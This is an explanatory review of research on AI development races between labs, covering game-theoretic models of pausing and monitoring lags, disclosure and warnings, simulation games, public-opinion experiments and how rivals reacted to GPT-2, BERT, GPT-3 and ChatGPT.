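In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each one stops, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm is still developing, a disaster may strike that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which this happens, so a constant hazard of 1 means that disaster arrives after one unit of time on average. Once both firms have stopped, they keep earning from what they have built, with no further risk of disaster.

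Suppose first that each firm sees at once when the other stops. Continuing for another moment raises a firm's profits by some percentage, but it also exposes all its future earnings to the hazard. Let τ be the first moment when the hazard is at least as large as that percentage gain for two firms that are level. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm continues past τ in any equilibrium. A firm that stops at τ knows that its rival will notice and, now alone in the race, will want to stop too.

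Competition still matters before τ. In one of the paper's examples, two firms that always split the market equally stop at a capability of 1.0. If customers move towards the more capable firm, the leader ends up between 1.9 and 3.5.

### Slow news can keep a race going

Now suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. News arrives at rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω, and a higher ω means more transparency. Until then, a firm can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped. The firm that stops first is in a bad position during the delay because its rival keeps improving and the danger continues.

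Fudenberg and Koh work this out for firms whose profits are e^(αx − βy), where *x* is a firm's own capability and *y* is its rival's. The number α is the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's development lowers them. The discount rate, *r*, measures how impatient the firms are, and λ is the hazard. The paper's example uses r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. Dividing each payoff by the firm's current profits gives:

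- 1/r = 10 if both firms stop now.
- 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1.18 if both race forever.
- 1/(r + λ + β) = 0.74 for a firm that stops while its rival never does.

(These numbers break one of the paper's stated conditions, that *r* be larger than α − β, but all the payoffs remain finite.)

A firm that stops against a rival that will follow once it notices gets something between 0.74 and 10:

0.74 + (10 − 0.74) × ω/(ω + r + λ + β).

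If this is less than 1.18, neither firm wants to stop while the other is racing, and racing forever is an equilibrium. The two values are equal at

ω = rα/(λ − α + β) = 1/15.

If the average detection delay is longer than 15 units of time, both firms may race until disaster strikes, although stopping together would be worth more than eight times as much to each of them. Equilibria in which both stop also exist when detection is slow, so the worst outcome is possible but not inevitable.

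The transparency needed here is modest. Disaster arrives after one unit of time on average, so with an average delay of 15, the news reaches the rival before the disaster only one time in 16. Even that small chance makes stopping first worthwhile, because a stop that the rival copies is worth so much. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that, for states racing towards superintelligence, the difference between mutual restraint and mutual racing is so large that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation". The transparency needed depends on how dangerous the race is, though. If the model's hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the average delay would have to be below 7, and the news would have to arrive before the disaster about 19% of the time.

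Even when detection is fast, each firm prefers the other to stop first, because the second firm to stop earns a little extra in the meantime. But the firms lose value while neither stops, and the detection delay limits the reward for holding out. Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected overshoot past τ therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

### Faster news can also stop a pause

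So far each firm has known that its rival would stop if it saw a good reason to. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm assigns only probability *p* to this, and believes the rival will otherwise never stop. They call a rival that never stops "crazy", but a lab whose leaders don't believe in the danger would behave the same way.

If two firms plan to stop together, each can cheat by continuing until it sees that the other has really stopped. A firm that does this while its rival stops as planned gets

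W = (r + ω)/[r(ω + r + λ − α)],

which is less than the 10 it would have got by stopping on time. A firm that does this while its rival never stops gets 1.18 instead of 0.74. Stopping on time is therefore worthwhile if

p × (10 − W) ≥ (1 − p) × 0.44.

If *p* is 8.3% and the average delay is 3, W is 4.64. The left side is then 0.44 and the right side is 0.40, so the firms can stop together. If the average delay drops to 1, W rises to 6.88 and the left side falls to 0.26. Faster news reduces the loss from waiting, so each firm would rather wait for the other, and if both wait, neither stops.

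Faster news has the opposite effect on a firm that is willing to stop first and hope that its rival follows, because the firm loses less if the rival notices sooner. The middle columns of the table give the lowest *p* at which each way of stopping works.

| Average delay | *p* needed to stop together | *p* needed to stop first | What can happen at *p* = 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5% | 24% | Firms may stop together or race forever |
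| 1 | 12% | 11% | Firms always race forever |
| 0.5 | 18% | 7.9% | Stopping first is worthwhile |

The firms can no longer stop together once the average delay falls below about 2.3, but stopping first doesn't become worthwhile until the delay falls to about 0.56. Between those two values, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

The recovery is weak at first. Fudenberg and Koh prove an upper limit on the probability that two firms race forever even though both are willing to stop. At *p* = 8.3%, the limit is 90% with an average delay of 0.5 and still 30% with instant news. At *p* = 20% and an average delay of 0.5, it is 12%.

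Faster news also does harm only within a narrow range, which in this example is *p* between about 7% and 12%. Firms that trust each other more than that can still stop however fast news travels, and below about 5% no speed of news helps. Other values of α, β, λ and *r* would move the range, and nobody has measured what labs believe about each other.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summed up the lesson as "trust, but verify" in *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026). He concluded that slowing down requires systems for sharing information about AI development and tools for checking that the information and the slowdown are real. The model gives more support to the need for sharing information than to the need for checks, because it assumes that news of a stop is always true. The analysis therefore doesn't cover a lab that announces a pause and secretly carries on.

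### Slowing down without stopping

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down or pause without stopping permanently. Each firm chooses any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Profits depend on capability through α and β as before, and *r* is again the discount rate. The model adds a safety threshold, the highest capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, which rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster arrives at hazard rate λ, and the danger continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

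Pacing in this model means keeping level with the threshold by developing at speed *g*. Take α = 0.5, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r = 0.4, with a hazard that is the same everywhere above the threshold. If two firms start level on the threshold and pace forever, their profits grow at g(α − β) without any risk. Divided by current profits, that is worth

P(0) = 1/[r − g(α − β)] = 3.33,

where the 0 is their distance above the threshold. If both race forever, each gets

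R(0) = 1/(r − α + β + λ),

which is 2.86 at a hazard of 0.15. Both firms would then rather pace. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.10, racing is worth more even though both firms do it, and no agreement to pace can last.

Firms are less willing to pause once they have passed the threshold. At a hazard of 0.15, two equally advanced firms that can observe each other perfectly will pause only if they are no more than 0.34 units past it, a distance that racing firms cover in about 0.69 units of time. Beyond that point, they would lose more from forgone growth while waiting for safety research than they would from the danger, so they keep racing. A disclosure can therefore come too late to make both firms pause, even if it would have done so earlier.

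### How long a lab can hide its progress

In the version with a monitoring lag, firms have internal models. A firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed time *L*, after which the firm deploys it and everyone sees it. The capability starts to earn money or cause danger only at deployment.

The firms can sustain pacing with a simple threat. Each paces until it sees anything other than pacing, then races forever. A firm that secretly starts racing builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* in the period of length *L* before its rival reacts. The rival can't close this gap because both firms then move at full speed.

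Let B(L) be what the cheating firm gets, divided by its profits when its first extra progress is deployed. If *s* is the time since then,

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg + λ)s) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − α + β + λ)s) ds.

In the first integral, the cheater's own progress raises its profits at rate α, while its rival, which is still pacing, lowers them at only βg. In the second, the rival is racing and lowers them at rate β. The factor in front of the second integral accounts for the lead the cheater has built by then. In both integrals, discounting and the risk of disaster reduce the value of later profits.

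With a constant hazard, both integrals are easy to solve. Let m = r − α + βg + λ and n = r − α + β + λ. Then

B(L) = 1/m − (1/m − 1/n)e^(−mL).

At a lag of zero, this equals 1/n, the same as if both firms had raced from the start. It rises towards 1/m, the payoff from cheating that nobody ever discovers. Fudenberg and Koh prove that pacing can last as long as B(L) is no larger than P(0). The longest lag that permits it, L*, therefore solves B(L*) = P(0), which gives

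L* = (1/m) × ln[(1/m − 1/n)/(1/m − P(0))].

The payoff from pacing is 3.33 in every row of this table. At a hazard of 0.15, *m* is 0.20 and *n* is 0.35, so B(L) = 5 − 2.143e^(−0.2L). Setting this equal to 3.33 gives e^(−0.2L*) = 0.778, so L* is about 1.26. At a hazard of 0.20, B(L) = 4 − 1.5e^(−0.25L), and L* is about 3.24.

| Hazard λ | Payoff if both race | Payoff from cheating never discovered | Longest lag that permits pacing |
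|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.00 | 10.00 | None |
| 0.12 | 3.13 | 5.88 | 0.46 |
| 0.15 | 2.86 | 5.00 | 1.26 |
| 0.20 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 3.24 |
| 0.24 | 2.27 | 3.45 | 8.02 |
| 0.30 | 2.00 | 2.86 | Any |

In the table, the lag matters only when the hazard is between 0.10 and 0.25. Below 0.10, firms would race even if their rivals saw everything immediately. At (1 − g)α, which is 0.25, and above, a firm has no reason to cheat even if nobody will ever find out, because the extra danger to itself outweighs the lead. Between these two values, firms can tolerate a longer lag when the hazard is greater.

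Faster safety research also helps. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 at a hazard of 0.15 raises L* from 1.26 to about 2.84. The model treats safety progress as fixed, but the calculation suggests that labs that share safety methods would need to watch each other somewhat less closely.

The model does not specify a unit of time. If one unit were a year, the limit L* at a hazard of 0.15 would be about 15 months, longer than the three to nine months that Kokotajlo guessed labs wait before announcing a capability. If development, discounting and danger all ran four times as fast, the limit would be under four months, and by his estimate many labs would wait longer than that. A lag that is harmless now could therefore become too long if AI speeds up AI research.

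### What a shorter lag can't do

Racing together remains an equilibrium however long or short the lag, because a firm that expects its rival to race regardless only loses profits by slowing down. A shorter lag can make pacing possible, but firms will pace only if each expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by giving an outside assessor continuing, employee-like access as an "embedded evaluator".

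These results depend largely on the threat to start racing again. Gan studies labs that each choose a constant share of computing power for research, so they can't punish a rival later. In his illustrative scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. A voluntary pledge to follow the same rule would collapse, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Gan took several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumed others, so his estimate of the gap is only as reliable as those judgments.

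L* is probably too high for real labs. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, a hidden model is idle until its developer deploys it, but real labs use internal models to write code and run experiments. A lab that raced in secret could use its hidden models to extend its lead faster, which would raise the payoff from cheating and shorten the lag that pacing can survive. Internal models might also cause a disaster before anyone outside the lab sees them.

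In the model, both firms also agree on how dangerous the technology is. If instead one lab put the hazard at 0.20 and another put it at 0.05, the second would race even with perfect monitoring, and the first would soon see it racing. Monitoring could help these two labs only after someone persuaded the second that it had underestimated the danger.

### Warnings that a rival may not believe

A lab that warns a competitor of danger has a motive to exaggerate, since a frightened competitor may slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, studies two labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

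The paper calls its first result a hysteresis trap. Labs fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a threshold of risk for acting, and even compelling warnings don't lead them to act together. More evidence may not help, because a lab may already believe the warning and still think that acting on it alone would be a mistake.

The second result is that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing only the evidence that makes a warning look more severe. In an invented example, a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. Dangerous models fail a certain type of test half the time, and safe ones fail it 10% of the time. If the lab announces one test in advance and the model fails, the rival should raise its estimate to 56%.

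But suppose the lab could have run ten such tests and shown only the worst result. A safe model would fail at least one of ten tests about 65% of the time, if the tests are independent. The same failed test should now raise the rival's estimate from 20% to only 28%. An honest lab has the same problem if its rival can't tell how many tests it ran. A lab could avoid this by announcing its tests beforehand and publishing all the results.

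The paper concludes that a warning is most credible to rivals that are close to verifying the evidence themselves. In the example, a rival whose estimate was 28% should raise it to 66% after seeing its own model fail a new test, whatever it thought of the first lab's motives. The first lab also has less reason to exaggerate if it expects the rival to find out soon.

A lab may find it hard to choose whom to warn. The labs best able to check a warning are usually those with almost equally capable systems. In the 2013 model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, these are also the labs most likely to cut corners on safety when they learn how close they are. A lab a year behind may have no system capable enough to repeat the test on, so it would need access to the warning lab's system or an assessor that both labs trust.

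Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes all competitors take the danger more seriously. If the winner takes nearly everything, the pressure to deploy first remains, and competitors that rate their own prospects above their rivals' may speed up. According to the paper, a warning shot is likely to slow the race only if it leads to rules that change the payoffs, such as legal liability or an agreement to share windfall profits.

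Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* contains a similar reversal. When the danger ends as soon as both firms stop, raising it makes them stop earlier. But when the danger continues after development ends, raising it by the same amount at every level of capability prolongs the race, because firms that may lose everything anyway have less reason to be careful. To slow the race, a warning would have to persuade labs that further development adds to the danger. Telling them only that the danger is already high could prolong the race.

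### When telling only some people helps

Selective disclosure can also mean telling one audience before another, which need not mislead anyone. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a frontier lab that decides when attackers and defenders get access to a new AI model. Defenders benefit from having better AI than attackers, and early access gives them that lead. If both sides get the model at the same time, attack improves as much as defence.

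The paper applies this to successive releases of real frontier models, with capabilities estimated by a panel of language models. Giving defenders early access remained the lab's best choice across the range of estimates, and it made attacks less frequent. Estimates from language models are weak evidence about how large the benefit would be, but the reasoning fits Anthropic's early access programme for Mythos.

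Early access does less to build trust between labs. Defenders with access can test whether the model finds flaws in their own software, but rivals without access still have to rely on what the lab tells them. Giving rivals access would let them check the lab's claims but might help them catch up.

### Why the one-shot models give different answers

*Information Hazards in AI Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, describes the danger that competitors in a one-shot race may cut corners to win if they discover they are close. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that are exactly level can hold a slower pace, because each knows that if it speeds up, its rival can respond.

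The models also concern different disclosures. The 2013 and 2023 models concern each lab's capability relative to its rivals. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns only that its rival has stopped, so a published test score wouldn't be enough. Pacing depends on regular, prompt information about internal capabilities, which a lab could provide without revealing its methods. A series of charts like OpenAI's perplexity curve would show more than a single one about whether a lab was keeping to an agreed pace. The early-warning model concerns evidence of danger, and the main difficulty is getting a competitor to believe it.

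Like the one-shot models, these models leave out any public or government that could respond with rules, and including one could change the results considerably. In the example with a hazard of 0.15, a fine of a tenth of all a cheating firm's future earnings would double the longest tolerable lag, from about 1.26 to 2.51.

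## Forecasts, simulation games and survey experiments

The formal models assume that rivals weigh profit against danger in a fixed way, but real executives, officials and voters may behave differently. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked forecasters how the launch would affect the race. Researchers have also watched people play labs and governments in simulation games, or have shown survey respondents different news about AI and compared their opinions.

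### OpenAI's forecasts before GPT-4

OpenAI used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI recruited forecasters to predict how changes to the timing of GPT-4's launch, its publicity and the way the model was sold would affect concrete indicators of this risk. It chose the forecasters for their record in forecasting competitions.

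The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration. The report names two of these, delaying GPT-4's launch by another six months and launching it more quietly than GPT-3. It omits the questions, the indicators, the probabilities and the number of forecasters, so readers can't tell whether the forecasters expected a six-month delay to slow rivals by months or by days. OpenAI gave acceleration risk as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch, but didn't say whether the forecasts had changed the launch date.

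OpenAI had also learned from recent releases that a quiet launch can do little to slow a race, especially when people can easily try a model's new abilities for themselves. The report gives no example, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November.

That caveat matters because OpenAI had less confidence in the quieter launch, which is the better test of whether telling people about a capability speeds up a race. A quieter launch changes only the publicity. A six-month delay holds back the product and the revenue as well as the news, so a prediction that it would slow rivals is weak evidence about the effect of disclosure in particular.

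A separate OpenAI study of GPT-4's effect on international stability found that the model would most likely have an international impact by raising demand for competing products in other countries. A foreign company could respond to that demand without learning anything from OpenAI's test scores.

Citing competition and safety, OpenAI withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power, the data and the training method. But it published dozens of test results, including a score in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. If the forecasters were right about publicity, keeping the methods secret would have removed only part of the danger.

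Forecasters' records in competitions are weaker evidence here than they seem, because competitions score predictions only against what actually happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a rival will announce a similar model within six months of a heavily publicized launch, and 55% after a quiet one. (These numbers are invented.) OpenAI can launch GPT-4 only once. If it publicizes the launch heavily, nobody will find out what would have happened after a quiet one, so nobody can score the 15-point difference OpenAI wanted to know.

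Both experts and professional forecasters in a 2022 tournament underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, as Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*.

OpenAI called its approach experimental, and the exercise is best read as a record of what informed people expected in early 2023. The report credits Kokotajlo and three others with the acceleration forecasting. Kokotajlo later came to think that rivals will race hard regardless, and if he is right, a quiet launch would now achieve very little. A six-month delay would also have given governments and the public a later start. OpenAI asked only about acceleration, so the forecasts can't show whether the delay would have been worth that drawback.

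### Playing out a race

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. Four teams, usually of two or three people, play the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues base their paper on 43 games, totaling nearly 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four of the games were for AI companies, and in at least ten, most of the players worked in AI development or governance.

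Each turn covers two years and works like this:

1. Each team chooses two policy actions, such as signing a treaty or hacking a rival, and divides its research effort among projects.
2. The teams commit to their choices without seeing one another's. They can keep their policy actions or their research secret.
3. The facilitator decides what happens, and handles the secret choices privately.

Through research, the teams get closer to AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

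When all research in the game was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. This fits the fear that openness causes racing, though published research in the game can give away methods as well as reveal who is ahead. In one typical pattern, a basic breakthrough became public and several companies then tried to build the most advanced AI at once. A lab that published only a test score might not set off the same rush.

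Secrecy did not prevent conflict in the games. The paper lists theft of model weights and research secrets among the most common events in all the games. Players who had failed to secure their systems sometimes discovered near the end that a rival had taken everything they had built. In quite a few games, the side in second place learned of the leader's project from public research or by spying, and attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In the formal models in the previous sections, a lab that falls behind can cut corners or slow down but can't sabotage its rival.

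The games even provided some evidence in favour of openness. Military build-ups seemed to destabilise them less than build-ups of hacking capability did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this may be because armies grow in public, while teams could prepare cyberattacks in secret. Another possible reason they mention is that players saw cyberattacks as a smaller breach of international norms.

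Agreements to slow down were rare. After the teams signed one, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. The game's rules made cheating easier if the teams had put little effort into verification, so the link between verification and cheating resembles Fudenberg and Koh's result about monitoring lags but isn't independent support for it.

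No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI over safety concerns, although the facilitator offered the choice in almost every game and many players already knew and cared about AI risk. Some teams paused development earlier, and those games often ended better.

The game's structure probably explains part of the players' refusal to wait. A game lasts between four and five hours on average, and players know roughly when it will end. On the last turn, a rival has no time left to retaliate, so the threat that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's models is gone. A real lab has to consider next year's customers and regulators, unless its leaders think that only being first to superintelligence matters.

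The government teams usually reacted late. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or closing in on the most advanced AI. This delay was partly built into the game, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues had designed it so that companies would outpace any government that didn't act early. Attention to safety could also fade after strong early action. They concluded that changing how companies develop AI takes "more than just providing information" and that incentives have to change too, but they still favour compulsory transparency, at least towards government officials.

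They acknowledge other weaknesses. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They filled out record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism community, whose members tend to be unusually worried about AI.

The games' biggest weakness as evidence about disclosure is that the teams chose what to keep secret. A team that publishes may already be more competitive, or more confident, than one that hides its work. To isolate the effect of information, a facilitator would have to run the same scenario many times and randomly decide whether the teams can see one another's progress. Without that, the games are good for finding reactions that a modeller might overlook, such as the attack by the runner-up, but they can't show how likely a real lab or government is to react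 that way.

Simulation games have continued to influence forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, drew on wargames, extrapolated trends, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI, according to the summary Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Because it combines these sources, the scenario can't serve as a separate test of the games' results.

### Telling the public that AI is close

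Survey experiments make groups comparable by randomly assigning the information each person receives. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang used one to test timeline statements on 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses. The date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A fourth group received no timeline.

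UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier AI timelines generally didn't make people more worried about job losses or more willing to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Taken together, the three groups given a timeline were more concerned about technological unemployment than the group without one, but they wanted the same policies.

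When each forecast was considered separately, only the 2060 one significantly increased worry about losing jobs. Menon and Zhang thought people might have found the distant date more credible, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). If so, rivals may believe an alarmingly early forecast that the public doubts.

The null result doesn't rule out small effects. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that divides people about evenly, comparing two groups of that size would usually detect a difference of 8 percentage points but would probably miss one of 3. The experiment was also about jobs, and people who read that AI could soon escape human control might react differently. They might want rules for frontier labs even if they don't want a basic income.

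In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) and 2037 among the public. Most voters would therefore learn more from a truthful timeline than a rival's engineers would, as long as the voters believed it.

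Warnings about catastrophic risks from AI seem to be more persuasive when they describe a real incident than when they cite AI executives. In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the consultancy Engagious tested arguments for worrying about these risks. The first-round message cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, and was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The second-round message replaced the three executives with a simple account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and was considerably more persuasive. The rounds were weeks apart and the incident was in the news, so the change in wording may not explain the whole difference.

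People who already know the subject are harder to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard. Their average estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI rose by 6 percentage points, with 29 people raising their estimates and 6 lowering them. None of the ten experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The study had no comparison group, and people who attend such an event may be unusually open to its message. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave short readings to people with experience in machine learning and found no significant change in their beliefs. Both studies relied more on arguments than on new evidence, and an engineer who has heard all the arguments could still change her plans when a competitor publishes a surprising result.

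### Support for rules, and the race with China

News may fail to increase support for regulation because support is already high. In June 2026, 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute campaigns on the issue, but academic studies have found similar views. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and found that they knew little about AI, expected it to harm the labour market and wanted governments to intervene. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in seven countries chose between hypothetical policies with randomly varied features, and tended to prefer safety to innovation and international rules to national ones.

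Where opinion is already this favourable, disclosure might do more by making AI a higher priority for voters than by changing their minds. A voter can want an off switch for AI and still vote entirely on food prices. Few of these surveys would show whether disclosure made people care enough to call their representative.

Information can also reduce support for regulation. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) described AI's effects on the environment as either good or bad, and the positive description lowered support for regulation. Labs publicise the benefits of their models at least as energetically as the dangers, so the overall effect of what they tell the public could be to raise or lower support for regulation.

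Large randomised tests of messages about a race with China are scarce. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early test, from before ChatGPT, of how to communicate the dangers of an arms race. Recent evidence comes mostly from ordinary polls. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of Americans considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Three times as many thought China was ahead as thought the United States was.

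Voters can want their country to lead in AI without wanting it to race. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters who had to choose preferred stricter rules, even if China might take the lead as a result. But the poll presented both sides of the trade-off, whereas voters in a political campaign may hear only that China is winning. Testing whether that message weakens support for safety rules would require showing it to a random half of the respondents.

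Some newer experiments address the question more directly. *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences* is a registered design for testing how different kinds of information about AI change people's views, including their support for regulation and global cooperation. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* has a planned sample of 1,500 participants, with 250 in each main group. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 13 percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question, so a null result would not rule out smaller effects that matter politically.

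### Asking people with authority

The reactions of legislators and officials are more informative than those of voters, who can't regulate a lab themselves. Schiff and Schiff (2024) tested how US state legislators respond to different ways of presenting AI (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Stories about its social, ethical and economic effects were as persuasive as expert information. A lab that publishes only benchmark scores may therefore depend on journalists or campaigners to turn them into something legislators will act on. Even a persuaded legislator needs time for a bill and the votes to pass it.

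Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for regulating AI was higher in the second survey. The difference may have other causes, because exposure to ChatGPT was not randomized and there was also a year of news coverage, lobbying and public debate. But these officials could try the capability for themselves, which is a much stronger form of disclosure than a written paragraph that gives a date.

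## What rivals did after capability news

Google's engineers could try ChatGPT for themselves, as could the local officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed. Google's reaction is unusually well documented because some of its executives later testified about it in an antitrust trial. Evidence about other companies comes mostly from interviews, press reports and a few internal messages. Capability news usually came with something else that could have spurred rivals, such as a published method, a product they could test or a competitor's growing number of customers.

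### GPT-2 and its imitators

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, and published a paper describing it. OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news and online abuse. It released the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, nine months later.

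After OpenAI announced GPT-2, other people built similar models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how a student in Munich replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing it after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model in August 2019, partly to show that it was feasible. In September, Nvidia published the code for an 8-billion-parameter model based heavily on GPT-2's design.

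Some groups also copied OpenAI's caution. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their text generator, GROVER, in stages, and Hugging Face held back some of its internal models. But most of the people who compiled these examples worked at OpenAI, which had an interest in seeing others adopt its policy, and the examples don't show what the other groups would have done if OpenAI had not acted first.

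Besides the announcement, the imitators had OpenAI's paper and its smaller models, and the Brown students had free computing power from Google. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable for GPT-2 because OpenAI had already described the design. The effect of publicity alone is easier to see among would-be abusers. After the first wave of media coverage, they used public forums to discuss misusing GPT-2, but these discussions had declined by mid-May, and few participants seemed to understand the technology well enough to do much with it.

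### What worried Microsoft

In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates why he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead. Their exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), later became an exhibit in the Google antitrust case. It is good evidence of motive because Scott wasn't writing for the public.

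Scott admitted he had been dismissive when OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing to build the most impressive game-playing AI. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily replicate. Microsoft had the template for Google's model BERT, but still needed about six months to train its own version. Google had already been at least six months ahead, so it had a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models.

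Scott could also see the results in Google's products. Search had jumped 10 percentage points on a question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked, and Gmail's autocomplete was getting "scarily good". He concluded that Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

Google's decision to publish BERT's method did little to help Microsoft catch up quickly, because Microsoft lacked the infrastructure to use it. But trying and failing to copy BERT showed Microsoft how far behind it was, whereas the far more spectacular game-playing demonstrations had not worried Scott.

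Confino (2024) writes that the exchange ultimately kick-started Microsoft's investment in AI, but Nadella's reply suggests that the exchange mattered less than that. He praised Scott's email for explaining "why I want us to do this", so he had probably already favoured a deal with OpenAI. Much of what Scott wrote is redacted and may include other reasons.

### The surprise of GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper of May 2020 contained few new methods, but it surprised people by showing how much better a language model became when OpenAI made it far larger. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, later studied how similar models spread. It ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the factor that sped up their spread the most, ahead of donated computing power and open-source tools. DeepMind and Google's AI labs seemed to have lacked mainly the insight that such models were so useful and that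 they improved so predictably with scale.

The study's best guess, based on one analyst's judgment, was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. It also estimated that GPT-3 appeared 11 months earlier than people in the field would have expected, using a weighted average that relies mainly on trends in the computing power used to train AI models. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told the analyst that his colleagues had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

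This case is the best evidence in the record that news of a capability alone can speed up a rival, but the analyst couldn't separate the effect of the paper from that of the later hype, or from what people at other labs had already heard privately. OpenAI had delayed the paper by some months and tried to write it without hype. The hype came later, when people with access to the model began posting demonstrations on Twitter.

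DeepMind's response also stayed hidden for a long time. It trained Gopher, its own very large language model, in November and December 2020 but published the results about a year later, so anyone dating its response from its announcements would have placed it about a year too late.

### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By 22 December, the New York Times had reported that Google saw such tools as a "code red" threat to its search engine, according to SiliconANGLE (2022). Managers were reassigning teams to develop AI prototypes and products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*. In February 2023, Google began a public pilot of its chatbot, Bard, one day before Microsoft announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. Judge Amit Mehta found in the antitrust case in 2024 that Google had sped up the launch.

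Google already knew that chatbots were feasible when ChatGPT came out, since it had introduced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021. Its search chief, Prabhakar Raghavan, testified that the company had held the technology back because of concerns about false and toxic answers. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reported the Justice Department's claim that Google was protecting its search monopoly. On either account, Google learned from ChatGPT that many people wanted a chatbot despite its mistakes, and that a competitor was winning them over.

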